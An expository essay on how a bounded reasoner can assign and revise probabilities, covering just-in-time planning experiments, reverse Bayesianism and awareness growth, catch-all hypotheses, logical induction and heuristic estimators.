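Ho and colleagues left open how people find a good simplification without planning a route 128 times. Chen and colleagues propose that people build the simplification as they plan, rather than choosing it in advance. In their "just-in-time" model, a person starts with almost nothing represented, imagines moving along a route, and adds an obstacle only when the route is about to run into it. The person may also forget obstacles that they haven't used for a while. In two experiments, the model's predictions of which hidden obstacles people would reveal correlated with their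 behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the value-based model. On memory for obstacles, the two models were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

Chen and colleagues then designed a task to distinguish the models. Fifty people predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing off obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but removing them would not have changed the bucket it fell into. It had only about a 50% chance of hitting others, but hitting them would change the bucket. The value-based model predicts that people will remember the second kind better, but they remembered the first kind better. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and the value-based model's at −0.65.

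The result fits the regress objection well. An obstacle in the ball's path looks relevant until people work out where the ball goes next, and by then they have already represented it. To leave out the useless obstacles, they would first have to run the simulation that leaving them out was supposed to simplify.

Chen and colleagues also compared whole planning methods, much as bounded optimality requires. They generated 40 random mazes and scored each method by the length of its route, the amount of search it needed and the number of obstacles it represented. The just-in-time method scored best for most weightings of these measures. The value-based method scored best only when search had no weight and the number of obstacles had little. Representing everything scored best when search had a high weight and the number of obstacles had a low one, which makes sense because the just-in-time method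 has to plan again each time it meets a new obstacle.

In both of Chen and colleagues' tasks, it is easy to find what is missing. The obstacles stay in view and matter only when something comes close to them, so looking just ahead is enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar local search could work in logical reasoning, but they have not tested it there. It would probably fail in cases like Fermat's last theorem, where nothing close to the problem pointed to elliptic curves.

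## Adding sentences over time

People who plan a route "just in time" add obstacles to their picture of the scene as they go, and a bounded reasoner can add sentences to S in the same way. Economists and philosophers call adding a new sentence "awareness growth". The reasoner then has to decide whether and how to change the probabilities it already holds. Bayes' theorem describes how to respond on learning that a sentence already in S is true, so it doesn't cover this case.

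Christiano's fixed-set algorithm would require the reasoner to recompute everything whenever sentences are added. This repeats most of the work and may change the probabilities of the old sentences even though no evidence has come in. Most writers on awareness growth have therefore looked for a rule that changes existing probabilities as little as possible.

### Keeping the old ratios

A farmer sees that the barometer reads lower than it did last night and thinks of two explanations. Either a storm front is arriving (probability 0.6), or one of the children has carried the barometer up the hill (probability 0.4). The farmer then thinks of a third explanation, that the barometer is leaking, and gives it probability 0.2. The probabilities of the first two must now sum to 0.8.

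Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the farmer scale both down by the same factor. The front gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the children get 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In general, if P is the old assignment and P⁺ the new one, then for any two incompatible sentences A and B with positive probability,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

The rule has this name because adding a possibility is the reverse of eliminating one. If the farmer later rules out a leak, he or she uses Bayes' theorem to divide 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. The rule allows any probability below 1 for the leak, not just 0.2.

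The leak is an example of expansion, where the new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones. In refinement, the new sentence divides the old possibilities into finer ones, as when the farmer realises that a front may be strong or weak. The farmer then splits the front's 0.48 between the two kinds, and no old probability changes.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They build the list of possibilities from the actions a person could take and the consequences the person can imagine. Each possibility specifies one consequence for every action, so two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 possibilities. Discovering a third consequence expands the list to 3² = 9, while discovering a third action splits each of the original four in two. Their key assumption is that becoming aware of more actions or consequences doesn't change how people rank gambles with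 known odds. Schipper (2025) reports in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that an experiment that added new outcomes to lotteries did not reject this assumption.

The same rule covers discoveries about sentences the reasoner had represented but ruled out. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. If the doctors gave probability 0 to a link between the water and the fever, updating by Bayes' theorem could never have raised it, since 0 multiplied by anything is 0. Under reverse Bayesianism, discovering the link lowers the probabilities of the other possibilities by the same proportion. In a later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can also eliminate some of the old possibilities.

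The rule suits a bounded reasoner because scaling a table takes little computation. It also fixes a problem with maximum entropy, under which adding a sentence D that implies A raises P(A) from 1/2 to 2/3. Under the rule, P(A) stays at 1/2 because adding D is a refinement: D is true only in some of the cases where A is true.

But the order of additions now matters, even when the sentences and the evidence are the same. If the reasoner starts with A at 1/2 and splits that half equally to make room for D, it ends with P(A) = 1/2. If it starts with D at 1/2 and splits the other half equally between A and "not A", it ends with P(A) = 3/4. Participants in the workshop that Hahn describes wanted the order to make no difference in the long run, and reverse Bayesianism alone doesn't ensure that.

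### When the new sentence bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational people often break the rule. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they were planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility that hadn't occurred to you.

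The ratio changes because the party adds another way for a warm friendship to lead to the visit. To use invented numbers, suppose that before the sighting you would have given probability 0.010 to an affair that leads to such a visit, and 0.001 to a warm friendship that leads to one for some ordinary reason. After the sighting, the affair has probability 0.010/0.011, or 0.91. If you then add the party and give a warm friendship that leads to the visit through it 0.029, the affair has probability 0.010/0.040, or 0.25. The odds have rationally moved from ten to one in favour of the affair to three to one against it.

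A reasoner that had kept only the figures 0.91 and 0.09 could not make this correction, because it would also need to know how improbable the visit was under each explanation. Discarding those conditional probabilities saves memory but makes it harder to add a new explanation later. Steele and Stefánsson point out a similar case in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether an observer's motion affects the measured speed of light, and the relative probabilities of those views changed once Einstein proposed special relativity.

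Refinement can change the old ratios too. You are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, with probability 0.5 for each. It then occurs to you that the dialogue, in a language you speak poorly, may be easy or hard. The owner of the cinema has simple tastes, so you give easy dialogue 0.8, and you associate easy dialogue with thrillers. If thrillers have probability 0.7 given easy dialogue and 0.3 given hard dialogue, the probability of a thriller is now

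0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

One could object that you knew about the owner's tastes all along and should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you lacked a link needed for the inference, and that awareness growth supplied it. That link, "the dialogue is easy", is an intermediate sentence. A bounded reasoner adds a lemma B between A and C to change the probability of C, and a rule that kept the old ratios would prevent this. The objection to reverse Bayesianism is therefore more damaging for a bounded reasoner than for the agents philosophers usually discuss.

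A defender of reverse Bayesianism can divide the change into two steps. The reasoner first adds the sentence and keeps the old ratios, then learns something further that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as ad hoc because the second step would be learning with no apparent cause. Their objection is fair for a person who has a single thought about film dialogue. But in a designed reasoner, adding a sentence and checking it for consistency with the others can be separate operations, and the second may run much later. Reverse Bayesianism is a reasonable rule for the time between them.

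Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, which requires only that the old probabilities remain correct on the assumption that one of the old possibilities holds. The birthday example satisfies it, because the affair still has probability 0.91 if you set the party aside. The principle fails in the film example, where every film is still a thriller or a comedy, whether its dialogue is easy or hard. The old possibilities therefore cover everything, and the principle would keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. They leave open whether a rational person can ever violate the principle in a case of expansion.

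### The same form, different answers

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents two cases that have the same logical structure but seem to need different treatment. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The second-to-last row of the table gives examples of sensible probabilities.

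| | The other tenant | The other tails |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at first | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| Equivalent to the last of these at first | "A tenant is singing" | "The coin lands tails" |
| New possibility | Another tenant | Stonehenge |
| Sensible probabilities afterwards | One-third each | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |
| Ratio that stays the same | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |

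If reverse Bayesianism covers every pair of incompatible sentences, the new possibility gets probability 0 in both cases. In the flat, the probability that the landlord is singing must keep the same ratio to the probability that Bob is singing and to the probability that a tenant is singing. The last two therefore stay equal, and the other tenant gets 0. Steele and Stefánsson had proposed applying the rule only when the new sentence is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. This works for the flat, but for the coin it keeps heads and lion equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads and lion get 0.45 each, and a fair coin becomes more likely to land tails than heads.

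Mahtani concludes that no restriction on the form of the rule will help, because the form is the same in both cases. She thinks people already have attitudes towards many possibilities that have never crossed their minds. Someone visiting Bob for the first time in what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. The difference would be hard to explain if neither had any prior attitude towards that possibility.

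Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds with a two-stage process in which the reasoner first revises the set of possibilities it recognizes, then extends its probabilities to the revised set. In Mahtani's cases, the first stage would have to establish that the other tenant is another person who might be singing, whereas Stonehenge is another design for the same side of a coin.

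A designed reasoner can obtain this information by keeping the reasons for its probabilities. The 0.5 for heads comes from the fairness of the coin, which concerns its two sides, not the designs on them. The 0.5 for the landlord comes from counting the people in the flat. A reasoner that stores these reasons, and not only the two figures of 0.5, can tell the two cases apart and work out new probabilities when the list of people or designs changes. Its attitude towards a sentence outside S would then be a way of calculating that sentence's probability on request, which fits Mahtani's account without requiring the reasoner to store a probability for every sentence in advance.

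Schipper raises a more technical difficulty. Suppose an agent has 90% confidence in a prior that gives a sentence p probability 1/2 and 10% confidence in another that gives p probability 2/3, and it acts on whichever prior it trusts most. When it becomes aware of a second sentence, q, it has to extend each prior to the four combinations of p and q, and the rule permits many ways to do this. If the agent divides its 90% equally among ten extensions of the first prior, each gets 9%, which is less than the 10% it gives to a single extension of the second. The agent now acts on a probability of 2/3 for p instead of 1/2, although it followed the rule for both priors.

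This depends on the agent choosing a single prior. An agent that averaged the two priors would give p a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after adding q. But averaging takes more computation, so a bounded reasoner may well act on its best single model. Schipper uses the example both to criticise reverse Bayesianism and to generalise it, and still expects the rule to be useful in economics.

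There may be no single correct rule for updating probabilities when a reasoner adds sentences, which is called awareness growth. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asked in 2022 whether the arguments for updating by Bayes' theorem extend to this case. Those arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support different rules for awareness growth.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

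Reverse Bayesianism assumes that the reasoner started by dividing all its probability among the possibilities it had thought of. The reasoner could instead reserve some for a "catch-all", a sentence that is true if none of those possibilities is right. The farmer might start with 0.48 for a front, 0.32 for the children and 0.20 for something else. When the farmer thinks of a leak, it can take 0.15 from the 0.20 without changing the other two probabilities. Schipper's example is an urn from which someone has drawn only red and blue balls. Red has probability 1/2, blue has 1/4, and a new colour has the remaining 1/4. After a green ball appears, the reasoner splits that last quarter between green and the colours still unseen.

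The catch-all makes expansion a kind of refinement, so Bayes' theorem needs no replacement. But nobody knows what the catch-all predicts. Suppose the wind shifts, which has probability 0.9 if a front is arriving and 0.1 if the children moved the barometer. Let q be the probability of a shift if the explanation is something else. The probability of a front becomes

(0.48 × 0.9) / (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.20 × q).

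The probability of the front is 0.93 if q is 0 and 0.65 if q is 1, but the ratio between the front and the children is 13.5 to 1 in either case. Some philosophers have therefore suggested leaving the catch-all without a definite probability and using only the ratios between named hypotheses. The farmer can then say which of the two explanations is better, but can't calculate whether irrigating is worth it, because that depends on how probable the front is overall.

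De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that not knowing what a catch-all contains is different from knowing nothing about it. She imagines someone who is given a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or poetry, but has never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book is quite likely to be neither a novel nor poetry. Likewise, a physicist who knows how often scientists have abandoned successful theories has some reason to expect that today's theories will be replaced. Conversely, a person may fully understand two hypotheses and still have no idea which is more probable.

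Her examples show that there is sometimes a principled figure for the catch-all, but they don't give a general method for finding one. The most practical method for a bounded reasoner is to keep a record of its own omissions. Steele and Stefánsson trace this idea to a 2013 model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. If the right explanation was missing from the farmer's list in 10 of 50 earlier puzzles, 0.2 is a sensible reserve for the next one, provided it resembles the others. The record helps less with q, because the explanations missing from different puzzles may have had little in common.

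Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all, because "something else" seems to refer to a complete set of possibilities that the agent cannot survey. This worry is weaker for a reasoner that works with sentences. If S contains A and B, the reasoner can write the ordinary sentence "neither A nor B is true" without listing the alternatives. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may have such a sentence, and deny only that rationality requires one.

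To act on the catch-all, an agent needs a value for it as well as a probability. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and who attach a utility to those consequences in advance. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) applies a similar approach to an agent that suspects its causal models are incomplete. The agent gives each action a probability of producing a surprise and revises these probabilities as it gains experience. It also estimates how well it would do after a surprise that forced it to abandon its current models. It can therefore take the risk of surprise into account without describing the surprise.

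Adding sentences after a surprise suits a farmer trying out a new crop. It doesn't help with missing lemmas, because a reasoner that leaves out a lemma may stay undecided about the conclusion, and then neither answer would surprise it.

New possibilities may also come from someone with a motive for mentioning them. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies contracts in which one party doesn't know the other's costs and may not have imagined how high they could be. If a supplier points out that its costs could be higher than the buyer had thought, the disclosure is itself evidence, and the buyer may be able to use it to rule out some types of supplier. The analysis therefore preserves probability ratios only among the remaining types. It also requires "wariness", which means the buyer must give at least some of the new possibilities a positive probability.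 Reverse Bayesianism alone would allow the buyer to give them all 0.

### Logical induction

All these rules assume that the reasoner is coherent over its current set, both before and after the set grows. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Scott Garrabrant describes any use of a finite set as assuming logical omniscience on the sentences in it. He adds that the assumption is useful because it makes a reasoner predictable enough to prove things about. His description is accurate for a reasoner that requires full coherence over S, but not for one that also limits how deeply it checks.

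His alternative is to let a program run forever and study how well it answers an endless series of questions. The questions have to get harder as the program gets more time, because any program that searches for proofs will eventually settle any given provable sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues developed this idea into logical induction, in which the reasoner covers more and more sentences without limit.

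They describe the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. The theory has four parts:

- **Prices.** Each day the reasoner publishes a table of prices. The table has finite support, which means that only finitely many sentences have a price above 0. Every other sentence has a price of 0.
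- **A deductive process.** A separate program publishes a growing list of theorems, and every theorem appears eventually. On day n it might list everything with a proof of at most n symbols.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at the current prices. It is efficient if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
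- **The criterion.** No efficient trader may make unbounded profits while risking only a bounded loss.

Each day, a trader's cash and shares have a total value under each assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent, by truth-table logic, with the theorems published so far. Under the criterion, the trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit over time.

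Suppose a program can output only one number, and the market prices "it outputs 0" at 80 cents and "it outputs 1" at 70 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.50. At most one of the sentences is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and gains at least 50 cents. One such mistake doesn't violate the criterion, because 50 cents is a bounded profit. If the market made the same mistake about a new program every day, the trader's total profit would grow without limit. The market therefore has to learn that such pairs of sentences exclude each other, even though it hasn't run the programs.

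The trader's orders have to change gradually as prices change. If a trader bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and otherwise sold one, then at any price there would be an outcome in which it gained at least 50 cents. A trader that moves gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. This lets Garrabrant and colleagues construct a reasoner that meets the criterion. Their algorithm limits the budgets of the efficient traders and combines them into one large trader, adding more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain no more than a tiny amount that day, in any outcome. The permitted gain halves each day, so the total is bounded.

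The reasoner's probability for each sentence converges, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If no efficient method predicts the later digits of π, the probability of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 1/10 as n increases. The reasoner also learns to describe its own current probabilities accurately, and it trusts its future probabilities more than its present ones.

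The criterion requires the table to grow. If neither a sentence nor its negation is in the table, a trader can buy a share of each for nothing, and one of them is certain to pay $1. If a reasoner has room for only 1,000 prices, a trader could look at 1,001 new sentences each day, together with their negations. At least one of these pairs would be missing from the table, so the trader would gain at least $1 a day at no risk. Therefore, no reasoner with a fixed memory can be a logical inductor. This argument depends on the convention that missing sentences have a price of 0. If traders could deal only in listed sentences, no trader could exploit a reasoner that listed nothing, and the criterion would be trivial.

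### Why the criterion can't choose today's sentences

An agent with a fixed budget needs to know which sentences to track today. It cannot use the logical induction criterion to decide this, because the criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets the criterion. An agent could price every sentence at 0 for its first million days, follow their algorithm from then on, and still be a logical inductor.

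There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. If a program could find, for each sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 0.1 of its limit, it could estimate any sentence's limiting probability to within 0.1. That is accurate enough to produce a contradiction, because a program like d could use the estimate to compute the probability of its own output and then do the opposite.

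The pressure to add sentences also doesn't depend on their usefulness. A trader can profit from a missing sentence about the colour of the barn as easily as from one about storm fronts. The marginal rule compares the computation a sentence requires with the decisions it would improve, but logical induction makes no such comparison. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast it converges, and doesn't "think about what to think about". Andrew Critch, a coauthor, and David Krueger also wrote in a 2020 research agenda that the theory gives no useful estimates of the computation needed.

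Logical induction shows that a reasoner can have sensible probabilities without being coherent at any finite time, and that a designer can test those probabilities against limited opponents instead of requiring full coherence. To apply this to a bounded reasoner, the designer would have to add a budget, a deadline and a measure of which mistakes matter.

### Assessing choices instead of sentences

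Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed the last of these in 2023 with a theory of bounded inductive rationality. For each decision in a series, their agent chooses an option and states how much reward it expects, without needing a probability for any sentence. They assess the agent against hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend options and predict the rewards for choosing them.

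The agent has to satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must have repeatedly tested the hypothesis's recommendations and found that they earn less than predicted.

For example, the agent might choose each day between a payment of 0.4 and a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is even. If the digits behave like random draws, the tickets pay 0.5 on average. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.5 offers more than the safe payment and won't be discredited by tests, so an agent that kept expecting only 0.4 would fail the second condition. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 loses an average of 0.4 credit per test, and the agent can ignore it once it has failed often enough.

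The approach fits an agent that cares only about certain results. The agent needs to assign a probability to a sentence about the colour of the barn only if one of its options depends on it. A hypothesis can use any sentences internally, and the agent judges it by the rewards from following its recommendations. However, each test may require passing up a better option, and the agent learns nothing about options it never tries. The conditions also apply only in the long run, so they don't determine which hypotheses to test first when there is time for only ten.

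### Revising an estimate as arguments arrive

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a different approach, a heuristic estimator that takes a mathematical quantity and a collection of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats the parts of the problem as independent until an argument shows a connection between them, and then it revises its guess. The arguments don't have to be proofs.

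One example is estimating the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) below a million. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a number chosen at random from that range is prime with probability about 0.0785. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, there would be about 1,000,000 × 0.0785², or 6,162, pairs. They are not independent, because if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes corrects the estimate further.

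| Arguments taken into account | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 6,162 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,324 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,665 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,425 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,136 |

The true number is 8,169. A reasoner can stop at any row with a usable answer, and it never has to store a probability for each of the million statements about individual numbers. The arguments serve as intermediate sentences, but the reasoner can use one to adjust its estimate without making it consistent with a whole table.

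The first argument makes the estimate worse, as partial checking did when it raised P(X) to 4/7. Someone who supplied only that argument could leave the estimator with an answer about 50% too high. As a partial safeguard, Christiano, Neyman and others proposed in 2024 that an estimator's current estimate should equal its prediction of what it will estimate after seeing more arguments, so that it doesn't predict a shift in a particular direction. This rules out some predictable errors, but it doesn't correct for arguments nobody has supplied. They also haven't found a general estimator with all the properties they want. Such an estimator would still need a separate method for deciding which argument to look for next.
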